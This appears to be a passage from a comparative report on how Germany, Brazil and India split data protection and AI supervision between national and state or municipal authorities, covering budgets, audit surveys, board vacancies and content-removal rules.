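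The effect on independence is harder to judge. With eighteen authorities, a government that wants to weaken data protection can underfund only its own, whereas a single regulator for all business would depend on one federal budget. The paper also makes the federal authority responsible for "data use", which could lead it to promote what it supervises. But the Bundestag would elect its president and the Bundesrat its vice-president, so the states would have some say in who runs it.

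### The law implementing the AI Act

For AI, the federation and the states argued from the opposite sides. Germany missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for member states to name their authorities. The ministry's draft of September 2025 made the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the main market surveillance authority. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the ministry deliberately passed over the federal data protection commissioner. The cabinet adopted a revised draft on 10 February 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the AI Act.

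The Bundesrat responded on 27 March with eighteen sets of comments, which the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) contains along with the government's replies. The most important dispute concerned AI systems that state and municipal bodies develop or use, for example in policing. The draft left the states to supervise these systems.

The state governments wanted central supervision instead. They warned that many separate authorities would interpret the AI Act differently, examine the same systems several times and compete for scarce specialists. Their best example was tax software, which the states develop jointly, with one state building a program that all of them use. Under the draft, up to sixteen authorities could have assessed the same program. The Bundesrat proposed that the assessment in the state that developed it should count everywhere,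 provided the other states used the program unchanged.

The government replied that federal supervision of state bodies raised serious constitutional concerns. It refused even a twelve-month transition period, because the Network Agency would have been in charge during it. It also rejected a request to study a binding "one tests for all" system run from the Network Agency. German constitutional law prohibits mixed administration, in which it becomes unclear whether a federal or a state body is responsible for a decision, so the government believes a federal centre can advise a state authority but cannot decide for it.

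To get around this, the Bundesrat suggested an interstate treaty that would let states transfer the task to a federal agency. The government said it would examine the treaty and the proposal on tax software. Neither appears among the responsibilities in the final law.

The Bundesrat and the government also disagreed about who should supervise AI in machines, medical devices and toys, which existing authorities, many of them in the states, already check. The Bundesrat wanted the Network Agency to do it, but the government kept the existing authorities. It argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI component separately from the machine it controls, and that manufacturers prefer a regulator they already know. The argument is reasonable if machine inspectors can call on AI specialists, but relying on it is risky if they cannot.

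State governments had a financial reason to want central supervision. The draft put the one-off costs for states and their municipalities at €28,000, an average of €1,750 per state. The Bundesrat called this unrealistic and said the states had not had time to produce a sound estimate. The federal government stood by its figures, which it had extrapolated from states that together do about three-quarters of all state-level market surveillance. It added that under the constitution, the level of government responsible for a task pays for it.

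The annual costs are larger. *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026) puts them at €49.4 million, of which states and municipalities bear €33.1 million, or about two-thirds. The Network Agency needs 35.2 posts for its specialist work and another 9.8 for support.

The Bundestag adopted the law on 11 June 2026, and on 10 July the state governments let it through without calling for mediation (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). It appeared in the official gazette on 28 July. The Bundesnetzagentur announced in *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026) that it was starting work immediately, almost a year after the EU deadline.

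| Whose data or AI use | Data protection now | Data protection under the 2026 plan | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most companies | State authorities | Federal commissioner | Network Agency, with exceptions for finance, media and regulated products |
| Federal bodies | Federal commissioner | Federal commissioner | Mostly the Network Agency |
| State and municipal bodies | State authorities | State authorities | Authorities chosen by each state |

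The law does give the states more help by setting up a coordination centre at the Network Agency that lends expertise to other authorities on request. Parliament added training courses and recommendations for inspections. The centre can also set up a joint federal-state committee on AI. None of this allows the centre to overrule a state authority.

Independence is a concern at both levels. A state authority may have to examine its own state's police. An independent federal chamber, made up of the Network Agency's president and two vice-presidents, supervises high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration and the courts. EU law requires a data protection authority or an equally independent body for these areas. The Bundesrat doubted that the chamber met this requirement, but the government was satisfied that it did.

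The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) sets special rules for federal tax offices. If the Network Agency suspects one of breaking the AI Act, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can enforce the Act. If the two cannot agree by a deadline, the case passes to the ministry, which then supervises its own tax administration.

Some states want a larger role in AI despite the Bundesrat's complaints about cost. North Rhine-Westphalia plans to be the first state with its own regulatory sandbox under the AI Act, where developers can build and test systems under official supervision. Botta (2026), in *Gerangel im Sandkasten*, supports the idea but criticises the draft for separating sandbox supervision from later market surveillance and for also splitting data protection supervision. A developer could follow one authority's advice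 and then have to convince another.

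## Brazil: a national data protection agency and thousands of municipalities

Brazil has one data protection authority for the whole country, whereas Germany has eighteen. Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) took effect in September 2020 and resembles the GDPR in many ways. Article 1 requires the Union, the states, the Federal District and the municipalities to follow it. A 2022 constitutional amendment made data protection a fundamental right and made the Union responsible for supervising it. States and municipalities are therefore regulated under the LGPD and supply information to the national authority.

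Brazil has more than 5,500 municipalities, many with only a few thousand inhabitants. A small town has broadly the same duties under the LGPD as the city of São Paulo. Besides health and school records, a town's files can include fingerprints from staff time clocks and social workers' reports on domestic violence, according to TCE-RS, the audit court of Rio Grande do Sul.

### What the agency can do to a public body

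The National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) can ask any public body how it uses personal data, tell it how to end a violation and open a sanctions case. It can fine private companies up to 2 percent of their revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per violation, but the LGPD does not let it fine public bodies. It can instead warn them, publicize the violation, block or delete the data, or suspend or ban its use.

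The usual argument for the exemption is that a fine only moves public money between budgets, and that in a poor town the money would come from the clinic or the school. Germany also exempts its public bodies from data protection fines, but Ireland has fined a government department €550,000.

The heavier sanctions that remain are hard to use. If the ANPD suspended a municipal health database, doctors would lose access to their patients' records, and patients would suffer for the town hall's mistake. The agency also cannot suspend or ban the use of data until it has imposed a milder sanction in the same case, and a warning does not count. In practice, this leaves the agency with warnings and bad publicity. TCE-RS points out that negligent officials can be held personally responsible, but that usually takes a disciplinary case or a lawsuit, which the ANPD does not decide.

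In July 2023 the ANPD issued its first fine, R$14,400, to a small telemarketing company. Three months later it gave the health department of the state of Santa Catarina a milder penalty, four warnings, after a security incident exposed medical data. The department had not kept its systems secure, had not told the people affected clearly and in time, and had not given the regulator an impact report and other information it had asked for. A few months after that, the agency sanctioned the INSS, the federal social security institute, for failing to tell people about an incident that had exposed their data. The INSS had to publish the violation on its website and in its app.

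The ANPD can act quickly against a large company. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, six days after the company's new privacy policy took effect, and threatened a daily fine. It lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to changes. Supervising municipalities involves thousands of small cases rather than a single large one, and the agency cannot threaten municipalities with fines.

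### An agency with few staff of its own

The ANPD began work in late 2020 as part of the president's office. The federal audit court, TCU, examined both the ANPD and the federal bodies it supervises. TCU's *Assessment of the Brazilian Data Protection Law* summarises the court's ruling of 15 June 2022, which found that the ANPD's legal structure did not give it the independence a data protection authority needs. The agency's advisory council was not operating, and the agency had no plans to regulate some subjects the LGPD had assigned to it. TCU recommended changing the agency's legal status.

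The government had started on one that same month, with a provisional measure that separated the authority from the president's office. The authority still had no career staff and relied largely on people on loan from other parts of government. In September 2025 another provisional measure turned it into a full regulatory agency, modeled on those for telecommunications and electricity. Congress made the change permanent in February 2026. The reform created 200 posts for data protection specialists, to be filled through a public competition.

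Even with every post filled, the agency would have one specialist for about every 28 municipalities, and it also oversees the states, the federal government and every private company. A new law on protecting children online, which took effect in March 2026, also made the ANPD responsible for supervising online platforms. Cases against platforms affect millions of users, so a sensible manager would probably put them ahead of a visit to a small town.

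### The survey in Rio Grande do Sul

In the autumn of 2025 TCE-RS sent an electronic questionnaire to all 497 municipal governments in the state. The questionnaire had 32 questions in nine groups, from planning to technical safeguards. The court extended the deadline by a week, to 10 October, and 477 municipalities (96 percent) answered.

| Has the municipality... | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
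| drawn up a plan for complying with the LGPD? | 51 | 94 | 332 |
| identified the personal data it uses? | 42 | 132 | 303 |
| appointed a data protection officer? | 82 | – | 395 |
| adopted a data protection policy? | 58 | – | 417 |
| trained the staff who handle personal data? | 50 | – | 425 |
| set up a record of how it uses personal data? | 11 | – | 464 |
| identified contractors and partners that process data? | 36 | 121 | 320 |
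| adopted an incident response plan? | 17 | – | 458 |
| taken security measures such as backups and access controls? | 347 | – | 128 |
| encrypted personal data? | 68 | 150 | 257 |

(Two municipalities left many of the questions blank, so some rows add up to 475.)

A resident who tries to use the rights in the LGPD will often fail. Some 377 municipalities had no mechanism for exercising any of them, including the right to see one's own data or have errors corrected. The same number had not documented a legal basis for any of their main uses of data.

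The court then rated municipalities high if they met more than 70 percent of the requirements, intermediate if they met between 40 and 69 percent, and low if they met less than 40 percent. It rated 3 percent high (about 14 municipalities), 5 percent intermediate (about 24) and 92 percent low (about 439). Even if all 20 municipalities that did not reply deserved the high rating, only about 7 percent of the state's municipalities would be rated high.

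Eleven of the questions counted for more than the others, although the court's report doesn't give exact weights. Eight of the eleven concern a document or an appointment, such as a security policy, a privacy policy or a data protection officer. Only one concerns safeguards in use, and 73 percent of the municipalities answered yes to it. A town with decent backups but no paperwork can therefore end up in the low group. The rating is a better measure of whether a municipality has a compliance programme than of how safe its data are.

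Some of the paperwork has practical uses, though. If hackers copy the files of a town that has never listed what it holds, the town can't tell its residents what the hackers took. And a yes on safeguards may not mean much, because the question grouped backups, access controls and activity logs together, so a town that only backed up its files once a week could answer yes.

### How far to trust the answers

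The municipalities assessed themselves, and TCE-RS acknowledges that their answers may be biased. The most obvious risk is that they made themselves look better, because the court that sent the questionnaire also audits their accounts. If so, the true situation is worse than the result of 92 percent rated "low" suggests. Some answers could also understate what municipalities had done. An official who didn't know about a privacy policy might tick "no" without asking the colleague who wrote it, and answering "yes" to several questions took more work, because the municipality had to attach the plan, policy or record.

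That requirement probably discouraged some municipalities from exaggerating. Only 19 said they had a training plan, which they had to attach, while 50 said they had held training, for which the questionnaire asked for no proof. The difference may be real, since a town can hold a course without a plan, but exaggeration in the unproven answers could also explain it.

Of the municipalities that answered, 178 said they did not share personal data with anyone outside the municipality. Many of them probably misunderstood what counts as sharing, because local governments pay salaries through banks and send information on poor families to a national register of benefit claimants.

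The answers on security incidents are even less reliable. Only 12 municipalities had recorded a breach of personal data in the previous 24 months, and 463 had not. The court warns that this may reflect poor detection as much as good security. A town without activity logs may never notice that someone has copied its files. Because so few municipalities can detect a breach and only 23 have a procedure for reporting one, the ANPD's breach reports cannot show how safe municipal data are. If town halls report more breaches in the next few years, it could well be because detection and reporting have improved.

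To find out how large these errors are, someone would have to visit a random sample of town halls, as Brazil's federal auditors have done to look for corruption.

### Lack of means or lack of interest?

A small municipality has good reasons to struggle with the LGPD. It may have no computer specialist and no lawyer who knows the law, and it often depends on private companies for its software. But some of the missing steps cost very little. A mayor can appoint a data protection officer by signing a decree that names someone already on the payroll. Five years after the law took effect, 395 municipalities still had not appointed one. Many mayors probably gave the law a low priority, which is understandable when the worst realistic outcome is a warning.

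Municipalities that had adopted a policy tended to do well on the follow-up questions. Of the 56 with a privacy policy, 54 had published it online, and 48 of the 58 with a data protection policy had used it to define the data protection officer's duties. This suggests that ready-made policies and forms would help, because municipalities seem to fail mostly at the first step. But the municipalities with policies are probably the larger and better-run ones, so the rest may not be able to copy them.

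Signing a decree can also change little in practice. At most 11 of the 82 municipalities with a data protection officer had a record of how they use personal data. This is the copying of outward forms that Pritchett and his colleagues describe. The state audit court of Rio de Janeiro found the same problem in its own audit, and the city of Rio concluded from it that naming an officer does not guarantee compliance.

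The most promising way to improve data security in many towns may be through their suppliers. The ANPD can fine a private company that runs a town's payroll or patient records, and because one supplier may serve many towns, a single case could improve security in all of them. The towns would still have to know who their suppliers are, and 320 had not tried to identify the outside organisations that process their data.

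### Federal bodies and the city of Rio de Janeiro

Federal bodies are also behind, although these ministries, universities and agencies have far more staff than a small town hall. The federal audit court (TCU) put 60 questions to federal bodies about their compliance with the data protection law, and 382 responded. It rated 17.8 percent of them at the lowest level, "insignificant", and 58.9 percent at the next level, an initial stage of compliance. Together, these two levels account for 76.7 percent of the bodies that responded.

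The municipalities of Rio Grande do Sul look worse than the federal bodies, even though they had three more years to prepare. The gap between 76.7 and 92 percent doesn't measure how much weaker they are, because the audits cover the same nine subjects with different questions and different levels.

The city of Rio de Janeiro, with about six million inhabitants, has its own data protection index. The city has a coordination office for data protection and a data protection officer in each participating department and agency. The officers fill in the questionnaire and must send evidence for every answer. According to *Relatório do Resultado do Índice de Avaliação da Adequação dos Órgãos* (Luz, 2026), a body receives one point for each requirement it meets in full, half a point for each it meets partly and none for the rest. Its index is its total divided by the maximum.

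| | Federal bodies | Rio Grande do Sul | City of Rio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed by | Federal audit court | State audit court | The city's own integrity department |
| Date | Ruling of June 2022 | October 2025 | 2025 |
| Bodies that took part | 382 | 477 | 54 |
| Questions | 60 | 32 | 33 |
| Proof | Self-assessment | Documents for some answers | Evidence for every answer |
| Result | 76.7% in the two lowest levels | 92% low | Average of 0.53 out of 1 |

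Rio's average rose from 0.4389 in 2024 to 0.5311 in 2025, crossing the 0.5 threshold between the "initial" and "intermediate" levels. The improvement is probably real, since Luz reports that the assessors demanded stricter proof in 2025 than in 2024. Still, the city was assessing itself. The group of bodies also changed, from 49 to 54, and seven did not take part, some because they were new.

The scoring also slightly inflates the index, because a body gets a full point for each question that does not apply to it. Suppose four of the 33 questions do not apply and the body earns 13 points on the other 29. It has earned about 45 percent of the points on the questions that apply, but its index is 17 divided by 33, or 0.52, and it counts as intermediate.

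The city's report compares Rio favourably with the federal executive, which it says averaged 0.44 in a TCU audit published in 2024. But the case number it cites belongs to the ruling of June 2022, so the report is most likely citing the older audit with the wrong year. If so, Rio has compared its 2025 result with federal figures at least three years old. Rio's own average in 2024 was also 0.44.

Rio is still a useful example. With specialist staff, regular courses and a yearly check, this large city got its departments to meet about half of the requirements, and compliance improved within a year. Few of the towns in Rio Grande do Sul could afford a similar office, though several neighbouring towns might share one.

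### Audit courts as substitute supervisors

Brazil's audit courts, which despite their name are not part of the judiciary, check how public bodies use public money. The LGPD gave them no special role. But the ANPD was new and small, and the audit courts already had trained inspectors, a legal right to information and regular contact with every public body in their territory. TCU opened its data protection case in 2020, the year the law took effect. The audit court of the state of Rio de Janeiro later did its own audit, and the city based its index on both.

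TCE-RS relied on its constitutional power to oversee the public administration and on its own rules for the surveys it uses to plan later inspections. The response rate shows how useful an existing relationship is, since mayors will usually answer the court that reviews their town's accounts every year, even if they ignore a letter from an unfamiliar agency in Brasília.

The audit courts also have some powers over municipalities that the ANPD lacks. The constitution lets them set a deadline for a public body to comply with the law, and they can fine officials personally when accounts are irregular or spending is illegal. A personal fine avoids the objection that taxpayers pay for the mistake. But it is doubtful that a missing privacy policy would often count as irregular accounts.

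In Rio Grande do Sul, the court has so far only assessed municipalities and advised them. It names the 20 that did not reply, gives the ratings as percentages and describes its task as guiding municipalities and encouraging compliance. It cannot impose the sanctions in the LGPD or decide for the ANPD what the law means.

The audit courts are not specialists in data protection either. They are good at checking whether a document exists but less well equipped to test whether a hospital's server is secure. Each of Brazil's 33 courts decides whether to look at data protection, how to ask and how to score the answers, so a town's chance of being checked depends on its state. Governors and state legislatures choose the members of the state courts, who are often former politicians and may be reluctant to embarrass mayors from their own party.

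It would make sense for the audit courts to collect the information through one common questionnaire and for the ANPD to follow up the worst cases. This would cost little and give the ANPD a picture of the municipalities that it cannot produce with 200 specialists.

### The AI bill

The ANPD may soon supervise AI as well. On 10 December 2024 the Senate passed PL 2338/2023, a general bill on artificial intelligence. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the bill had received almost 200 amendments before the parties reached a deal. The bill would classify AI systems by risk, based on their effect on people's lives and fundamental rights, and set different rules for each level.

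The Senate's version would set up a national system for AI regulation and governance (SIA). The ANPD would coordinate it, and existing regulators, such as those for banking and health, would oversee their own sectors. Under the constitution, only the president can propose laws that give federal agencies new tasks, so the government has sent Congress a companion bill to create the system. In a May article on both bills, Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) warned that the main bill could undermine the legal certainty it is meant to provide.

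States and municipalities would be in much the same position as under the LGPD, with enforcement mainly at the centre and duties for every public body that uses AI. As introduced in 2023, the bill set extra requirements for federal, state and municipal bodies that buy, develop or use high-risk AI. They would have to consult the public beforehand, guarantee people an explanation and a human review of decisions, and publish their preliminary assessments of the systems. If they could not eliminate or substantially reduce the risks, they would have to stop using the system.

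Most of the municipalities in Rio Grande do Sul could not do this properly today. To judge what an AI system does with residents' data, a town first has to know which data it has, and 303 of the 477 had not identified theirs. Such a town would probably ask the company selling the system to write the assessment. A central body could avoid some of this by assessing a widely sold product once for all municipalities, much as the German states proposed for their shared tax software. Each town would still have to judge its own use of the product.

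The bill has moved slowly since it left the Senate. It went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) lists Luísa Canziani as chair of the special committee and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's report. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a civil society group, counted twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025.

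On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because he wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Ribeiro was still writing his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*). By mid-July Congress had delayed the vote until after the October elections, according to the headline of Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November 2026 (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*).

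If the deputies amend the bill, it has to go back to the Senate, which helps explain why Motta wanted an agreement first. If they do not vote before the newly elected Chamber takes office in February 2027, the bill will survive, because the Chamber's rules do not shelve bills that come from the Senate.

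## India: a central data protection board and the state governments

Like Brazil, India has put a single national body in charge of data protection. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act), which Parliament passed in August 2023, provides for one Data Protection Board for 1.4 billion people. The states have their own inspectors for pollution and medicines, but the Act gives them none for personal data.

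The states still matter because they hold records on nearly everyone. Under an older law, state officials and senior police officers can also tell an online platform to take down a post, a power that Brazil's municipalities lack.

### One board for the whole country

From May 2027, data controllers will have to tell people what they collect and why, ask for consent unless an exception applies, and keep the data secure. After a breach, a controller must inform the Board and everyone affected. The Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), the government's summary, lists maximum penalties of ₹2.5 billion for inadequate security and ₹2 billion for failing to report a breach.

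Anyone with a complaint must first take it to the controller. If that does not settle the matter, they can file it online with the Board, which has six months to finish its inquiry and can extend that by up to three months at a time. Appeals go to the national telecommunications tribunal, according to *FAQs on Data Protection Board*, a guide from the industry body DSCI.

The Board depends on others to bring it cases. DPDP Wiki's *Data Protection Board of India*, a software vendor's page built from official documents, lists what can start an inquiry: a breach report, a complaint, a court direction, or a referral from the central government or a state. The Board's own suspicion is not on the list, so it has no grounds to open an inquiry if a state does not report a breach and nobody notices the damage.

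Unlike Brazil's agency, the Board will be able to fine public bodies, because the Act counts the state among the "persons" who can be data controllers and does not exempt it from penalties. But fines go into the central government's main account, so a fine on Madhya Pradesh would transfer money from the state government to the central government. A state run by an opposition party might well call such a fine politically motivated.

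The appointment process would make that accusation harder to answer. The central government appoints the chairperson and members for two years and can reappoint them. The country's most senior civil servant heads the committee that proposes a chairperson, and the top official of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology heads the committee that proposes the other members. Appointees who need the government's approval every two years may hesitate to rule against one of its ministries or to spare a state it dislikes.

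### A board without members

The government is bringing the rules into force in three stages. The provisions that create the Board took effect on 13 November 2025. Registration began on 13 November 2026 for consent managers, companies that let people give and withdraw permissions across many apps from one place. Nearly everything else, including the duties on security and breach reporting, starts on 13 May 2027, according to a timetable by Hogan Lovells.

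As of 14 November 2026, the Board had no chairperson and no members. The ministry had invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May, with a 30-day deadline, in the circular *Appointment to the post of Chairperson and other Members* (2026). An unnamed ministry official confirmed in November that the appointments were still not final, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

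On the same day, the ministry opened a website where companies can apply to become consent managers. The Board exists in law and has a website and an email address for queries, but it has nobody to decide cases. It is supposed to decide on the applications, but *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the announcement named nobody who could do so.

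*India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) describes a growing body of case law in which courts refer litigants to a board that is "absent in fact".

The vacancies have done limited harm so far because the main duties are not yet in force. Because members serve two-year terms, the government also had a reason not to appoint them too early. But new members will have about six months at most to hire staff and write procedures before complaints begin, and Brazil's data protection agency still relied on borrowed staff years after it opened.

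The budget figures come from *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026) by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, a parliamentary committee that examines the ministry's spending. The table converts the amounts to millions of rupees.

| Financial year | Ministry's request | Initial budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2025–26 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0 by 31 December 2025 |
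| 2026–27 | 200 | 100 | – | – |

The Board's initial budget for 2026–27 is roughly €1 million, and a single maximum fine would be 25 times that. Ireland's data protection authority had about 29 times the Board's budget in 2025 and still could not keep up with its complaints. Indian salaries are much lower, but the Board is also supposed to build its own computer systems for complaints and breach reports.

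The ministry told the committee that it had spent nothing because the rules were not ready until November 2025. It also mentioned a need for skilled staff. The committee asked the ministry to give the Board enough money, but a shortage of money cannot explain the Board's empty seats, since the Board had spent none of the money it already had.

### Which rules the states escape

State governments run welfare schemes, land registries, hospitals and police forces, so they are very large data controllers. The DPDP Act exempts them from some duties that apply to companies. Conventus Law published an analysis of these exemptions by a partner at the law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas.

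| What the data are for | What a state body may skip |
|---|---|
| Benefits, certificates and licences | Asking for consent, if the person consented earlier or the data are in an official database that the central government has listed |
| Any function under a law | Notice and consent |
| Medical emergencies, epidemics, disasters and breakdowns of public order | Consent |
| Investigating and prosecuting offences | Most duties, including breach reporting |
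| Research, archives and statistics, with no decision about the individual | The whole Act, if the work follows official standards |
| Work of bodies that the central government exempts for reasons such as security or public order | The whole Act |

Some of this is reasonable. A family that needs subsidised food cannot freely refuse to give the ration office its details, so asking for consent would be a formality. The office must still use the data only for the stated purpose, keep it accurate and protect it.

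The exemptions therefore relieve a welfare or health department mostly of paperwork, such as consent notices. It must still secure its servers and correct wrong entries, which is more expensive because it requires engineers and clerks, so the exemptions do little to help an understaffed department.

The exemption is more serious for the police. They must still take reasonable security precautions with investigation files, but they do not have to tell the Board or the people affected if those files leak. The Board cannot start a case on its own, so it may never learn of the breach.

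### The Samagra breach

Madhya Pradesh keeps a register of about 80 million people, called Samagra, to identify people for welfare schemes. In one district, someone complained that a person's entry had changed, although the district's officers had not changed it. The district administration told the state's electronics corporation, which runs digital projects for the government, and the case then went to the cyber police. This account comes from Free Press Journal's *Samagra Data Breach Raises Security Concerns Over 8 Crore MP Citizens’ Records*.

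In an earlier case, someone tampered with the entry of a senior civil servant, who received an automatic alert and went to the police. Free Press Journal also reports that after the later breach, officials tightened security and began to examine who had entered the system and whether they wanted to make money or cause damage.

To the district's credit, its officers could tell which changes they had made, and they reported the problem instead of hiding it. But the state learned of the breach from a complaint about one entry, so other false entries could have gone unnoticed. Editing a welfare register can also do a different kind of harm from copying it, because a false entry about income or family could make someone lose a benefit.

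From May 2027, a state in this position will also have to inform the Board and the people whose data were affected. To identify those people, it will need complete and reliable activity logs that show which of 80 million entries someone has altered.

In the eastern state of Jharkhand, a breach of the government's portal for traditional medicine exposed more than 320,000 patient records on the dark web. The database included diagnoses and doctors' login details, according to BeyondMachines' *The portal of a ministry of Jharkhand state, India breached*.

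Nobody knows how common such breaches are. In December 2023 a minister told the Rajya Sabha (2023), the upper house of parliament, that the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had counted 165 breaches of citizens' data between January 2018 and October 2023. That is fewer than three a month in the whole country, probably because many breaches go undetected or unreported. CERT-In told the parliamentary committee that it urgently needed more staff, and the finance ministry has since approved 214 new posts.

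### Staffing, audits and training in the states

Policy Circle's *DPDP Act* argues that many state IT departments have too few staff, audit their security irregularly and rely on cheap outside vendors. It adds that state forensic laboratories have large backlogs and that states often disclose breaches poorly. These claims are plausible, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no figures or sources for them.

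Better evidence comes from an evaluation of the central government's programme for digital public services, which the ministry summarised for the parliamentary committee. It found that the specialist teams supporting digital projects in the states varied in strength, that states had only partly adopted national technical standards, and that growing data flows were increasing security and privacy risks. The summary does not name the weak states or give their staff numbers. It is evidence that capacity is uneven, but not that most states are weak.

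India has no published equivalent of the survey in Rio Grande do Sul, where an audit court asked every town hall the same questions. A similar survey before May 2027 would show the Board which states have listed their databases and which keep proper logs. The national auditor already examines the accounts of every state government and could add data protection to its work.

The central government has instead offered training. On 8 July 2025 the ministry and two partner organisations held a workshop on the Act in Thiruvananthapuram, the capital of Kerala, as part of a programme to build capacity in the states. The workshop was for government bodies and industry, according to Digital India's notice, *Workshop on Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act, 2023*. The notice does not report any test of what participants learned or any change in what their departments did afterwards.

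Training can teach an official that a leaked patient file is a reportable breach, but it does not give the department another engineer, and the official may move to another post a year later. Shared tools might help more. The National Informatics Centre, the central government's IT agency, already works at state and district level and protects more than 10,000 government applications and websites. If it supplied logging and backups as standard, weak departments would not have to build them.

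The states also have a small role in compensating victims of data leaks. A government statement in Scroll's *Centre blocks websites leaking citizens’ Aadhaar and PAN details* explains that a victim can bring a claim under the Information Technology Act before the state's IT secretary, who acts as an adjudicating officer. This role will shrink in May 2027, when the DPDP Act repeals the Information Technology Act's rule that companies with negligent security must compensate victims. The DPDP Act does not replace that rule, so victims can get a company fined but cannot obtain damages from the Board.

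### Orders to remove content

The same Information Technology Act gives state officers much more power over platforms. Section 79 generally protects platforms such as X or YouTube from liability for what their users post, but a platform loses this protection if a government body notifies it of unlawful content and it does not remove the content quickly. Central ministries can send these notices, and so can state governments and their police, because India's constitution makes policing and public order state matters.

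Another provision, section 69A, has stricter conditions. Only the central government can use it to block content, and only on certain grounds, such as national security or public order. A committee examines the requests, and officials must record their reasons in writing. India's Supreme Court upheld the provision in 2015, partly because of these safeguards. A notice under section 79 can cover any kind of unlawful content, and no committee has to review it first.

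In October 2024 the home ministry launched Sahyog, a portal through which central and state agencies send their section 79 notices to platforms. In January 2025 a police inspector in Satara, a city in Maharashtra, told X to remove a 2023 post that called a senior ruling-party politician "useless". The inspector wrote that the post was likely to cause serious communal tension, according to a Reuters report on X's court filings.

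An officer can send such a notice in a few minutes. But to judge whether the post is illegal, the officer has to know the law on free speech and have some evidence that the post could lead to violence. The platform will often remove even lawful posts, because losing one post matters less to it than risking its legal protection by refusing. A police force without legal expertise can therefore enforce this law too much.

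In data protection, the same shortage of skills leads to too little enforcement. An agency has to investigate before it can fine anyone, so an agency without investigators can't issue fines. A content notice, by contrast, takes effect before any careful examination, which may never happen. Whether a weak agency does too little or too much depends largely on whether the law requires it to investigate before it acts.

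The Satara notice might also have come from an inspector who knew the law but wanted to please a politician. Excessive removals are not only a local problem. Reuters found that agencies had ordered X to remove about 1,400 posts or accounts between March 2024 and June 2025, and that more than 70 percent of the orders came from the home ministry's cybercrime centre. A fast procedure is still valuable for some notices, such as those that target fraud or images of child abuse.

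X challenged the system in the High Court of Karnataka in March 2025. It argued that section 79 only sets the conditions for a platform's immunity and gives officials no power to order removals, and that Sahyog let officials avoid the safeguards of section 69A. The court dismissed the case on 24 September 2025, and X appealed. Among other things, the court held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on the right to free speech, which the constitution grants to citizens. That holding would not stop an Indian user whose post was removed from bringing a case.

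### The higher rank requirement

Four weeks after the judgment, the central government changed the rules itself. Since 15 November 2025, only an official of at least joint secretary rank, or a director where there is no joint secretary, can send a removal notice. A police officer who sends one must be at least a deputy inspector general, several ranks above the inspector in Satara, and have special authorisation. The notice must state its legal basis, describe the unlawful act and give the exact web address. An official of at least secretary rank must review the notices every month.

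The change addresses part of the problem. Fewer people can send notices, and it is easier to hold a senior officer responsible for a bad one. Whoever drafts a notice also has to find a legal provision to name in it. But a deputy inspector general does not necessarily know free speech law better than an inspector, and may sign whatever subordinates have drafted. The same government that sent the notice also conducts the monthly review, and by then a post about an election or a protest may no longer matter.

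In February 2026 the central government loosened one of these limits by amending the October rules, which had allowed each state only one authorised police officer, to let states appoint more. A state the size of Uttar Pradesh, with more than 200 million people, could hardly send every urgent notice through one person. The same amendment cut the time platforms have to obey a government notice or court order from 36 hours to three hours.

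With three hours to act, a platform has little time to ask a lawyer or to query a doubtful notice with the officer who sent it. The centre raised the rank of the officers who decide, then left others much less time to catch their mistakes, so the decision rests even more on the officers' judgement.

### Synthetic content and the AI guidelines

The February amendment took effect on 20 February 2026 and mainly concerns synthetic content, meaning audio, images and video made or altered by computer so that they seem real. Services that offer tools for making such content must label it clearly and, where technically feasible, embed data that help trace its origin. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, check the answers by technical means and label those that are synthetic.

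None of the labelling duties fall on the states. A state police force does not have to test whether a company's labels survive when someone crops a video, and few forces could. The states send notices about particular deepfakes that break the law. Here, too, an officer can act without the skills to judge the case well. A genuine video that embarrasses a minister and a convincing fake can look alike, and a forensic laboratory with a backlog will not determine which it is within three hours.

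The ministry's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, are voluntary. They rely on existing laws, on the view that a separate AI law is not needed for now. They propose a central group of ministries and regulators to coordinate policy, an expert committee to advise it, and a national database of AI incidents. India's AI Safety Institute would do research and testing. The guidelines also recommend training for public officials and police, which would include state staff, but they do not make the states responsible for supervising AI developers.

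This division of work spares the states a task they could not do. It leaves open how failures in state welfare offices and hospitals would be reported to a central incident database, because departments have little reason to report their own mistakes under a voluntary scheme. A state that uses AI to decide who receives a benefit will still be a data controller under the DPDP Act. From May 2027, people who think the state has misused their data can complain to the Data Protection Board, if the Board has members by then.

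## Indonesia: a data protection law without its agency

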